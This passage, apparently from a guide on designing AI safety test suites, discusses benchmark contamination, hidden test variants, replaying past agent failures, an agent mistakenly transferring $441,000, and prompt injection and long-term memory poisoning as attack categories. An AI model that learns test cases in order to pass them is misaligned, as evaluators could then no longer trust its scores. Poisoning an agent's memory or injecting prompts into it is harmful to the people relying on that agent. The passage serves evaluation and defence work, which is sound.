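A model can learn the test cases, especially those in public benchmarks, which anyone can train on. Hidden variants help, but once somebody uses one to fix the model, it belongs with the shared tests and the testers need a new hidden one. Writing some tests after training has finished also helps. In September 2026 OpenAI revised the system card for GPT-6 Astra to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, information readers need to interpret a perfect score.

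Old tests also become too easy, but harder ones can detect progress again. OpenAI reported with GPT-5 that its standard test for disallowed content no longer usefully detected small changes in safety, and introduced a harder set based on real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes new, harder tests of the model's safeguards.

Some old tests may no longer be necessary. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studied the rules and checks that had accumulated in one person's system of AI agents, and replayed five past failures with and without their fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not happen even without the fix. This is a reason to re-examine old cases but not to delete them, because each condition was run only three times, and three runs without a failure are compatible with a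 failure rate of up to 63%.

Smaller models can also repeat old failures that larger models avoid. In one reported incident, an agent mistakenly transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. None of the five main models Wang and colleagues tested repeated the mistake, but the small model Llama-3.1-8B did. Once a developer's flagship model reliably passes a test, the developer should therefore run that test less often on the flagship but keep using it on smaller, cheaper models.

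Publicity also distorts a test plan. Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and 76 of them were prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. A team that follows conference talks and headlines would write many tests for prompt injection and few for shared databases. To prevent this, it can group its tests by mechanism, limit how many it writes for any one famous case, and look for mechanisms that have no tests. It should still test its defences against prompt injection, since such defences may be why so few of the harmful incidents involved it.

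The most dangerous mistake is to treat a missing precedent as evidence of safety. If a developer bases carry-over only on past incidents, a harm that has never happened scores zero, so its priority is also zero, however severe it would be. Lambros and Wilson's data contain a milder case. Practitioners ranked the poisoning of an agent's long-term memory fourth, but it came sixteenth in the incident data because the threat is new and has almost no public record. For three other risks that the data could not measure properly, Lambros and Wilson used only the expert vote.

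A developer can do the same by estimating carry-over from the candidate's abilities and marking the entry as having no precedent. For example, the payments model might send money to the wrong person. If the severity is 4, carry-over is set at 0.5 because the true value is unknown, and the last factor is 1 because no tests exist, the priority is 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.0. This is higher than the priority of any of the three harms in the first ranking.
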